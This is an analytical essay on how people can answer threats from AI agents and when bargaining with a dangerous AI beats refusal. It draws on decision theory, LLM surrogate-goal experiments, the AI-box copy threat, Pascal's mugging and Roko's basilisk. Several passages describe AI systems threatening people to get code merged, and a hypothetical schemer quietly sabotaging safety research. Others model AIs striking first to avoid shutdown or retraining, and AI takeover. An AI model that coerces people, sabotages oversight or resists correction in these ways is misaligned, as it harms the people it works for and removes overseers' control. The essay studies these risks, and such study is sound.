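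Both theories advise someone who has not yet been threatened to commit to refusing, if an AI is likely to learn her policy and choose its targets accordingly. The maintainer's project could publish a rule that it closes any submission accompanied by a threat, and could require two people to approve every merge so that no single frightened person can give in. The theories disagree about what someone should do if she made no such commitment and now faces a threat alone.

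### Yielding most of the time

Always refusing is disastrous if the threatener is not deterred, but always yielding makes threats worthwhile. Some defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) propose yielding at random as a compromise, just rarely enough that the threatener would do better not to make the threat.

For example, suppose two people are dividing $10. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first offers her $4 and keeps $6. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, he gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by making the unfair offer. She still gets $4 more than 80 percent of the time, which is better than always refusing. If he made an honest mistake about what is fair, they usually still reach a deal.

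The same method works for threats. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. In one version, if only one swerves, she loses 1 point and the other driver gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if neither swerves, each loses 100. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 points on average. Suppose one driver instead commits to going straight, and the other swerves 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 points, which is less than he would have averaged by agreeing to the coin toss.

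The driver who responds in this way loses 3.97 points on average, compared with 1 point if she always swerved and 100 if she never did. She accepts losing 2.97 points more than she would by always swerving in order to make the threat not worthwhile.

In a pure threat, the threatener gets nothing by staying silent. If the threatener gains *g* when the target yields and loses *c* when carrying out the threat, the target should yield with a probability below *c*/(*g* + *c*). The blackmailer in the first case gains $1,000 if her victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so he can pay 99.9 percent of the time and still leave her with an average loss of $1. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $2,000 on average instead of the $1,000,000 he would lose by refusing.

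The compromise works much less well if the AI loses very little by carrying out the threat. Suppose the agent gains 10 points from having its code merged and loses only 1 by publishing a hostile post, perhaps because a website might suspend its account. The maintainer could then yield at most 9 percent of the time, which is close to refusing outright. If she has no idea what the agent gains or loses, she can't work out a safe probability, and the proposal's supporters advise refusing.

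She would also have to follow through on the random draw. When the result is to refuse a threat that the agent will certainly carry out, CDT recommends ignoring the result, just as it recommended paying the blackmailer. Unless she has bound herself to the draw or follows something like FDT, she will yield every time, and an agent that knows this has no reason to hold back.

### When the threatener does not respond to one's policy

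These strategies all assume that the other side will take one's policy into account. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks this is often unjustified. Writing about bargaining between advanced AI systems, he considers the popular advice to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. The advice prevents conflict if nearly everyone adopts it or if the other side chooses the best response to one's policy. But someone who follows it has deliberately made her policy independent of the other side's demands to avoid exploitation, and the other side may have done the same.

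Each side therefore has a reason to commit to a large demand before it learns what the other has done, in the hope that the other will adapt. This is called a commitment race. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, they end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

The game of chicken shows how this can happen between careful players. Without a coin toss, going straight is the better choice for a driver who is more than 95.2 percent sure that the other will swerve. If both drivers are that confident, they will crash, and each will have made a reasonable bet given what they believed. A driver known to swerve 97 percent of the time also gives a good reason to go straight to an opponent who would never have agreed to a coin toss. To give him a reason to swerve instead, she would have to swerve less than 95.2 percent of the time.

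FDT doesn't remove the problem. Its followers can ignore information that would weaken their bargaining position, such as news that the other side has already committed itself. When both sides do this, neither responds to the other's commitment, and each must again choose without knowing what the other will do. DiGiovanni also doubts that two AI systems with the same decision theory would reach matching decisions, because they might model the situation differently or start from different expectations.

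He examines one proposed remedy, in which each side responds to a rejected offer with a counteroffer that is worse for itself and no better for the other, until they reach a deal that is poor for both but better than fighting. Neither side can gain by starting with a greedier demand. A misaligned AI might still refuse to take part if it is confident that the other side would back down from a fight, because agreeing to a procedure that rules out the worst conflict would only encourage the other side to ask for more. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

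DiGiovanni still thinks capable AI systems will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, because extreme demands are risky for whoever makes them. He is arguing against people who are confident of this for the wrong reasons. His argument also applies to a person who refuses to give in to an AI's threat because she expects a rational AI to have foreseen her refusal. The AI may have committed itself to the threat without considering her, or may have expected most people to yield and accepted that a few would not.

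A policy of refusal is therefore safest when the person threatened could bear the consequences of being wrong about the AI. The maintainer can safely announce that she rejects all code that comes with a threat, because the worst likely result is an unpleasant post. A hospital whose patients would die if an AI kept the records locked can't safely adopt the same rule unless it has working backups. Whether paying is wrong because it finances threats against others is a separate moral question. Deals that benefit both sides are different, since a reputation for accepting them attracts more offers instead of more threats.

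### Giving the threatener a harmless target

If some threats will be carried out whatever policy people adopt, it would help to make them less harmful. A surrogate goal is meant to do this. Someone gives an extra goal to an AI agent acting for her, so that others will threaten that goal instead of what she cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to treat it as equally bad if Alice burns $100 of her own money. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

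A surrogate goal removes the harm from a refused threat, but it doesn't make Bob's agent less likely to give in, so he may still have to leave the market. Unlike a vow never to yield, it leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to know whether her threat is fair or how likely she is to make it.

For this to work, Alice has to believe the agent treats the two threats alike. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the original threat, but that could backfire if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal and threatens him in the usual way.

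Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured how often a model gave in to each. They tried four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would answer the ordinary threat.
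- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation in a fresh conversation, where nothing revealed that the original threat was harmless.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The single prompt did much worse.

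The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat. For example, an agent with a surrogate goal should not start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The three-step procedure changed the models' behavior in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. The single prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but did not affect GPT-4.

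These results come from old models. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. That model refused so many of the translations in the three-step procedure that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results. Newer models may differ in either direction.

In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to get more varied and sensible behavior before they could test anything. Someone who lets an AI agent negotiate for her should therefore check how it responds to threats before relying on any of these strategies.

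In the experiments, the models could only give in or refuse, and no real opponent chose what to threaten. No one yet knows whether a hostile AI would believe that a surrogate goal is real and switch to the harmless threat. The method also helps little when a person faces the AI herself, because she can't simply decide to care as much about someone else's money as about her own reputation.

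## Does a threat that cannot be checked give a reason to comply?

A maintainer who receives a threat of a hostile post knows that AI agents can publish posts. But an AI could also threaten a harm that nobody outside it could observe, such as torturing simulated people on its own hardware. Making such a threat takes no effort, and the AI can claim any amount of harm. Three well-known thought experiments turn threats of this kind into arguments for complying. A person who believes the AI is manipulative has good reason to refuse in all three, although Pascal's mugging is hard to answer without giving up something plausible.

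### The AI that claims to hold copies of its listener

Stuart Armstrong's post "The AI in a box boxes you" (LessWrong, February 2010) describes an AI that, as in the AI-box games, has failed to talk a guard into releasing it. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him, all starting in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. Any copy that decides not to release it will be tortured for what feels like a thousand years. The AI then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

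The argument for releasing the AI has four premises:

1. The AI is running N conscious copies of the guard, whose experiences are indistinguishable from his.
2. If so, he should give a probability of N/(N + 1) to being one of the copies.
3. The AI will torture every copy that refuses and spare every copy that agrees.
4. The risk of torture outweighs whatever he would lose by releasing the AI.

Premise 2 concerns a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) give the example of a person who is sure of the time until she learns that her watch is broken. She has the same view of the world as before, but no longer knows where she is in time.

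Elga (2004) gives the best-known defense of the premise in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. They have created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and so should surrender.

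Elga supports this with a coin toss. Researchers copy a sleeping man called Al, and he and his duplicate wake with indistinguishable experiences. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads and doesn't affect the copying. Let *a* be the probability that someone waking should give to being Al. Then "heads, and I am Al" has a probability of 0.1 × *a*, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − *a*).

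In a variant, the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. According to Elga, whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10 percent. But he does know that one of the two combinations above is true. So if someone in the original case learned that one of them was true, he should also give heads 10 percent:

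0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1

This holds only if *a* is 1/2. With N copies, the same reasoning gives each of the N + 1 people an equal chance of being the original, so the probability of being a copy is N/(N + 1).

Elga rejects the objection that Al should trust his memories of being Al. On that view, whoever woke up in the variant would conclude that the coin had landed heads, even though it lands tails nine times out of ten.

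Azhar and colleagues think this argument is circular, because the claim about the variant is justified only if one already accepts equal probabilities. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that principles like Elga's confuse uncertainty with risk, since having no idea which of two people one is differs from knowing that the chances are even. These objections are little help to the guard, however, because refusing would be a terrible gamble even if he gave only a 10 percent probability to being a copy.

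The guard has a much better reason to doubt premise 1. Dr. Evil knows that the Defense Force never sends false or misleading messages, but the guard is dealing with an AI that will say whatever gets it released. Elga's principle determines how the guard should divide his belief if the copies exist, but not how likely they are to exist. If he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI is telling the truth, his probability of being a copy is just under 1 in 1,000, whether the AI claims a million copies or a trillion.

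This assumes that he doesn't treat his own existence as evidence that many people like him exist, though some philosophers think he should. Suppose the AI claims that there are a million copies of him, and the claim would otherwise have one chance in 1,000 of being true. On their view, he is then 99.9 percent likely to be a copy, and the AI can raise that figure by claiming more copies.

There is also evidence against the AI's claim. It has met the guard only through a text terminal, which tells it very little about his brain. If he can reach the off switch in ten seconds, each copy would have to run about three billion times faster than a human brain to experience a thousand years of torture first. And an AI that could run perfect copies of him could have tried out messages on them until it found one that worked, without needing to threaten anybody. (The threat might, of course, be the message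 that worked.)

If the guard is a perfect copy, he has the original's memories. They are accurate about the machine, though they mislead him about who he is. If the AI has instead invented his memories, nearly everything he believes about the world may be false. Elga's principle doesn't cover that possibility, and Elga thinks it reasonable to give such hypotheses very little credence.

### When the AI is telling the truth

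Armstrong also asks readers to suppose that the guard knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. The premises about the copies and the torture are then true by assumption, and the right answer depends on what the guard cares about and how he makes decisions.

A guard who cares only about himself and follows causal decision theory (CDT) is hurt by refusing only if he is a copy, and by agreeing only if he is the original. With a million copies, he should agree unless releasing the AI as the original would be a million times worse for him than being tortured. The original reasons the same way, so he releases the AI.

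If he instead gives the AI's claim a one in 1,000 chance of being true, he should refuse as long as its release would be at least about a thousandth as bad for him as the torture. Its release seems likely to be that bad, since an AI willing to torture people to get its way could also torture him once it was free.

A guard who counts the harm to everyone, copies included, and gives his own fate no special weight would compare a million people being tortured if everyone in his position refuses with one release if everyone agrees. If the release would kill eight billion people, he should refuse unless he thinks torturing one copy is worse than 8,000 deaths. Some people might think it is, and the AI could always claim to have more copies.

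A guard who follows functional decision theory (FDT) can refuse for the same reason as in the blackmail case, because an AI that can simulate him would foresee his refusal. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in reply to Armstrong's post, saying that he always presses the reset button in such situations and so will never be in one. As with blackmail, this reasoning doesn't settle the matter if the AI would torture copies that refuse regardless of what it expected the guard to do. The guard then has to weigh a million tortures against releasing the AI, because under FDT his answer also determines what the copies do.

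The AI might offer to prove that it has bound itself to carry out the threat. The guard has good reason not to look at the proof. He may not be clever enough to find a deliberate flaw in it, and if the AI knows he won't look, it gains less by binding itself.

In a harsher variant, the AI says that if the guard refuses, it will create millions of simulated people who face a choice like his, and torture them no matter what they answer. These people don't have to resemble him, so the AI needs no knowledge of his brain.

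The argument for complying with this threat relies on evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about one's situation. If the guard refuses, then the real guard must have refused too, because he is either the real guard or a simulation created because the real guard refused. The simulations vastly outnumber the one real guard, so he is probably a simulation and should expect torture. If he agrees, the real guard may also have agreed, and then there are no simulations and he is safe.

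Under CDT, this argument fails because the guard's answer can't change whether he is simulated. If he is, the AI will torture him whatever he answers, so he gains nothing by agreeing. A selfish follower of CDT therefore has less reason to comply with this threat than with Armstrong's original one. Someone who cares about the simulated people still has a reason to agree, because they would be tortured if the real guard refused. A follower of FDT asks, as before, whether the AI would have threatened someone it expected to refuse.

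Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion because it might make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own, each facing torture if it ever surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should not surrender. The Defense Force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil could respond by creating millions.

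The guard could counter the threat by promising to have a friendly AI later create a billion copies of him in this situation and give a happy life to each one that refuses. If both sides keep their word, he is 99.9 percent likely to be a copy that gains by refusing. He can't prove that he will keep his promise, but the AI in the box can't prove its claim either.

### Pascal's mugging

Armstrong's AI can strengthen its threat by claiming a larger number of copies. Yudkowsky (2007) had already described a purer form of this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands $5 and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

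The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The mugger's number is finite, so doubts about infinity don't help his victim. The argument for paying him goes as follows:

1. There is some probability, however small, that he will carry out the threat if the victim refuses.
2. The number of people he can claim to threaten grows faster than that probability shrinks.
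3. Each additional death adds equally to the harm, without limit.
4. One should choose the act with the highest expected utility, however improbable the outcomes that decide it.
5. Paying doesn't carry a comparable risk of causing the same harm.

Suppose the victim values a life at $10 million and gives the threat a probability of one in 100 quintillion (10⁻²⁰), however many lives the mugger threatens.

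| People threatened | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | $0.0001 |
| 1 trillion | $0.10 |
| 1 quadrillion | $100 |
| 1 quintillion | $100,000 |

By this reckoning, he should refuse to pay $5 to save a trillion people but should pay to save a quadrillion.

In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger has forgotten his gun and makes an offer instead. He promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep his promise, so the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over for an expected gain of 99 days.

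Some replies apply to threats but not to offers. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, holds that the threat is no longer a problem for someone who has committed to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. This rule doesn't exclude the deal in Bostrom's version, which is an offer. Even against a threat, the rule works only if muggers respond to it. If there is a tiny chance that this one doesn't, a large enough threatened harm makes that chance decisive again. A complete answer has to reject one of the last four premises.

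**Bounded utility** limits how bad any outcome can be, which contradicts premise 3. If the limit is equivalent to 10 billion deaths, the expected loss from refusing is never more than a tenth of a cent for the victim above. But he would then see hardly any difference between a disaster that killed 10 billion people and one that killed 20 billion. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on protecting AI agents from such offers, objects that a limit chosen to rescue the theory is ad hoc. The limit might also fail if the promised reward raised it, as a longer life could. And it helps only when the probability is tiny. At one chance in a million, the expected loss would still be 10,000 lives.

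**Priors that fall with the size of the claim** contradict premise 2. If the victim becomes 100 times less confident each time the mugger multiplies the number by ten, the expected loss shrinks as the number grows. Bostrom's Pascal initially reasons this way when he thinks the mugger much less likely to bring 20,000 livres than 100. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, takes up this reasoning and notes that the mugger doesn't object to it. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, any one person's claim to be in that position is correspondingly unlikely.

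A prior that falls this quickly can make someone almost impossible to persuade with evidence. If he starts with one chance in 10³⁰ that he can affect 10³⁰ people, he would need evidence about as strong as seeing someone correctly call 100 coin tosses in a row to raise that chance to one half. Yudkowsky raises a similar worry about penalizing any hypothesis that requires a lot of computation. Such a penalty would block the mugging, but it would also favor the view that distant galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop.

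**Ignoring tiny probabilities** means giving up premise 4. The difficulty is where to set the cutoff. Razdan proposes the probability that one's own reasoning is badly defective, since anything less likely than that is better explained as a mistake. But small risks add up, so a maintainer who ignored every risk below one in 10,000 could face a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 merges. A fixed cutoff also gives no guidance about a lottery in which every possible result falls below it. Razdan adopts a rule from the philosopher N. J. Smith under which the cutoff varies and can never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. This rule handles the lottery but not risks that add up over separate decisions.

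**The symmetry reply** denies premise 5. For all the victim knows, the mugger might kill the people if he is paid and spare them if he isn't. Some other being might also punish those who pay. Pascal's wager faces a similar objection, that a different god might reward only atheists. If these opposite possibilities are as likely as the threat, they cancel it out.

They have to cancel exactly, though. Suppose the chance of the killing is 10⁻²⁰ if the victim refuses and one part in a million lower if he pays. With 10⁴⁰ lives at stake, paying would still save 100 trillion lives in expectation. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one person argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the threat itself makes the killing more likely if the victim refuses than if he pays. Another replied that what is true of people in general may not apply to a being from outside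 the universe, and that if the mugger isn't such a being, he has begun with an outrageous lie. There is little reason to think these considerations balance exactly. Treating every unlikely claim as canceled by its opposite would also mean dismissing true warnings.

Balfour (2021) makes the problem harder in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. An everyday act, such as buying him a drink, has a tiny chance of affecting whether humanity survives. The mugger claims no special powers, so doubting them doesn't help.

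In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities. This is sensible advice for anyone who multiplies a guessed probability of 10⁻²⁰ by a number her opponent chose, because she cannot measure that probability and the result depends on it.

A person facing a manipulative AI can refuse without deciding which reply is correct. The AI can type a larger number as easily as a smaller one, so the number is almost no evidence of what it can do. If she complied, it could make another demand with a larger number. Remote possibilities, if they count at all, also count against complying, because an AI that would kill on such a scale to get its code merged might do worse with access to the servers. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution in 2007, but said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality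 than pay the $5.

### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk differs from the first two thought experiments in that nobody actually makes a threat, because the AI that would carry it out doesn't exist yet. Roko Mijic wrote on LessWrong in July 2010 that an otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not worked to create it, perhaps by torturing simulations of them. The idea is named after a mythical creature that kills with its stare, because only people who have heard the argument are supposed to be at risk. By a later account, Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI.

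Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for five years, which made the idea much better known. He rejected the argument but worried that someone might find a version that worked, and that readers might obsess over the idea. Roko had mentioned a person who had nightmares about it.

The argument for helping to build the AI can be put like this:

1. A powerful AI may one day exist that would have preferred people to create it sooner.
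2. It will be able to find out who knew about it and didn't help, and to punish them or copies of them.
3. It will do so, because the prospect of punishment makes people help now.
4. The punishment would be so bad that helping is the better choice.

Premise 3 is the weak point. By the time the AI could punish anyone, it would already exist, and punishing people could not change whether they had helped create it. For an AI that followed CDT, punishment would use up resources and achieve nothing. If the AI were benevolent, it would also count their suffering as a loss. Yudkowsky made this objection himself, arguing that the AI would have no incentive to carry out the punishment.

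The argument therefore needs an AI that reasons more like a follower of FDT and considers what people predicted about it in the past. If people in 2010 could foresee whether it would punish them, its disposition to punish might have led them to help create it sooner. People who are convinced that it will punish those who don't help need only ordinary causal reasoning to conclude that helping is a way to avoid punishment.

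An AI's policy of punishing people who don't help it can influence them only if their expectations depend on what it will really do. Suppose a person's help is worth 100 points to the AI, punishing someone uses up 1 point, and 99 people in 100 don't help. The policy then loses the AI an average of 0.99 points per person. To make up for that, it would have to make each person at least 0.99 percentage points more likely to help than if the AI were going to forgive them.

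A threat that cannot be checked seems to give no reason to comply. For it to give one, people would have to be able to predict what a system nobody has built will decide, and fear it less if it was going to be merciful. Yudkowsky argued that this kind of blackmail requires knowledge of the future AI that humans don't have. Someone who lost sleep over Roko's post was reacting to the post, and would have lost just as much sleep if no AI would ever punish anyone.

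Even if people could predict the AI perfectly, they could remove its incentive to make threats by refusing to help no matter what it threatened. As with blackmail, an AI that followed functional decision theory (FDT) would foresee this refusal and not adopt a policy of threatening people. So the kind of reasoning that might lead the AI to make the threat also gives people a reason to ignore it.

A policy of refusal wouldn't deter an AI that punished people regardless, for example because its designers had made it vengeful. But if the AI isn't punishing people to get their help, there is little reason to expect it to punish those who didn't help. Some LessWrong users imagined a rival AI built to prevent the basilisk, which might punish the people who had helped the basilisk. The symmetry reply is more convincing here than in Pascal's mugging, where the mugger's words are at least weak evidence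 of what he will do.

A present-day agent could tell the maintainer that future systems will punish everyone who rejected its code. But it cannot commit systems that don't exist yet to doing so, and it would make the same claim whether or not it was true. She can therefore disregard the forecast and review the code as she otherwise would.

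## When is a bargain with a dangerous AI better than refusal?

An AI that might fail if it turned hostile may prefer a guaranteed payment to taking that chance, and people may prefer paying it to risking its hostility. Such a bargain is better than refusal if the payment costs people less than the risk it removes, and if the AI would lose the payment by breaking its word. These conditions are hard to meet when neither side trusts the other.

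### A model of the bargain

Suppose an AI could turn on the people it works for. With probability p it would succeed and get everything it wants, which counts as 1. If it failed, they would shut it down and it would get 0, so turning hostile is worth p to it. People instead promise it a share s of what it wants, and it believes with probability t that they will pay. It accepts if

t × s > p

If the AI succeeds, people lose everything they have at stake, which also counts as 1. Without a deal, they lose p on average. If a deal would keep the AI peaceful and paying would cost them c, they gain from it if

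c < p

If the AI has a 10 percent chance of success and thinks people are as likely to break their promise as to keep it, the value of the offer to the AI (s) must exceed 0.2, while the loss to people (c) must stay below 0.1. No deal is possible if both sides value the offer equally, because giving up a fifth of everything would be worse for people than the risk. A deal needs goods that the AI values more than people do. For example, people would give up little to satisfy an AI that mainly wants its developer to store a copy of it instead of deleting it.

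The table shows the share that people would have to exceed for the AI to accept.

| AI's chance of success | AI is sure people will pay | AI thinks payment 50% likely | AI thinks payment 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | No deal |
| 60% | 60% | No deal | No deal |

The value of a deal also depends on whether the AI would turn hostile without one. If the chance of that is only 30 percent, the average risk is 0.03, and giving up more than that for a deal is a mistake.

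An AI might also accept the payment and turn hostile anyway, with probability h. If people pay in advance, they lose c for certain and still face a risk of h × p, so they gain only if c is below (1 − h) × p. With h at 0.4, the most they should pay falls from 0.1 to 0.06. If they pay only after the AI has kept its side, their average loss is h × p + (1 − h) × c. This is less than p whenever c is less than p, so the most they should pay returns to 0.1.

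Paying in advance also gives the AI more reason to turn hostile. If nobody can take the payment back, the AI gets its share s by keeping the peace and p + (1 − p) × s by attacking, where p is its chance of success. If s is 0.25 and p is 10 percent, attacking is worth 0.325 and peace 0.25, so an AI that cared only about the outcome would take the payment and then attack.

### Risk aversion and the damage from conflict

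An AI may settle for less if it dislikes risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes AIs that gain less from each additional unit of resources, so half the universe is worth more than half as much to them as all of it. If an AI valued any share at its square root, for example, a quarter of the resources would be worth half as much to it as the whole. With p at 0.1 and t at 0.5, it would accept anything over 4 percent. Offering that share could be worthwhile for people even if they valued the resources as much as the AI did.

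Conflict also destroys things that both sides want. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI had only a 10 percent chance of winning, it could expect 8 percent from fighting and people could expect 72 percent. Both would then gain from a deal that gave the AI between 8 and 28 percent. If the AI thought people would keep the deal only half the time, the deal would have to promise it between 16 and 28 percent.

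### Contract and property rights for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations already can. Salib and Goldstein's main reason is human safety, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. The developer can delete it, take anything it earns and break any promise made to it. It has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and threatening to punish it adds little because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these invented payoffs:

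| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Here "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

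A contract not to attack would not help, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a bare right not to be deleted would help. Such a right makes the AI better off only by making people worse off, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it once it became a burden. The right can work with the payoffs above, but not if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would then have to give up at least 1,000 to make obeying as good for the AI as attacking. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone, and if they left it alone, it would attack.

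Ordinary trade makes both sides better off. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, under a contract small enough for a court to enforce. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

The argument depends on trade lasting a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange has more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last, the expected total never reaches 5,000. An AI that traded once a day and expected a newer model to replace it within a year could expect a total of at most about 1,100. Larger gains per exchange would raise these totals, but an AI with a short future has less reason to protect a trading relationship.

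Even lasting trade doesn't guarantee peace, because each side should still attack if it is confident that the other will. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, partly to show AIs that people intend to cooperate.

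People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs did every job better. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines so that it could use every chip for its own goals. But if it were short of energy, it would gain by taking the energy that people need to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case.

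There is also evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is weak evidence about AIs, which could copy themselves and might not need their trading partners for long.

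### Paying early misaligned models

Developers could make deals much sooner, without waiting for new rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) proposes paying misaligned AIs that conspire against their developers but have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, illustrates the idea with an imagined case set in 2028. A misaligned AI called CoCo-Q is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its work but sometimes quietly sabotages safety research. Nobody notices, so its developer deploys a more capable successor, which is also misaligned, and an AI takeover follows. A deal with CoCo-Q might have revealed the problem in time.

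CoCo-Q has few good alternatives to bargaining with people. It could help its successor take over, but the successor may want something quite different, and CoCo-Q can't bargain with it now, as it can with people, because it doesn't exist yet. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to work in secret at something its developer had already failed to do.

In return for payment, the AI might demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research, report security flaws, or reveal the signals its copies use to collude. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission of misalignment and more for compelling evidence, since an admission alone would not convince skeptics.

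In the model, an AI that has a 1 percent chance of taking over and thinks payment is 50 percent likely would accept any offer above 2 percent of what it wants. Its help might reduce the successor's chance of taking over from 20 to 10 percent, which would be worth up to 10 percent of what people would lose in a takeover. So a deal can benefit both sides even if they want the same resources, because people are paying to avoid a much larger danger than the one this AI poses.

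The payment would be a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In most cases, the foundation would invest the money until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its word. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless, such as a cause it favored or computing time to think about its own values.

### Why not just lie to the AI?

Before payment is due, people who intend to cheat can do everything that honest people would do. They can make the same promise, get the same help and keep the money. This is a strategy-stealing argument. (In mathematics, such an argument shows that a player could copy any winning strategy an opponent had.)

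In the model, the AI's choice depends on whether it believes people will pay, not on whether they will. If it can't tell an honest promise from a false one, a false promise gets the same behavior from it and saves people c. But an AI that understands this will believe neither, so even honest people's promises become cheap talk and they can't make a deal.

The AI may be able to tell honest promises from false ones, at least slightly. Suppose people offer it a share of 0.22, and it thinks an honest promise is 50 percent likely to be true and a false one 40 percent. The honest offer is then worth 0.11 to it and the false one 0.088. If a rebellion has a 10 percent chance of success, the AI accepts only the honest offer. Redwood Research similarly argues that people have an incentive to make real commitments if AIs are good at detecting fake ones.

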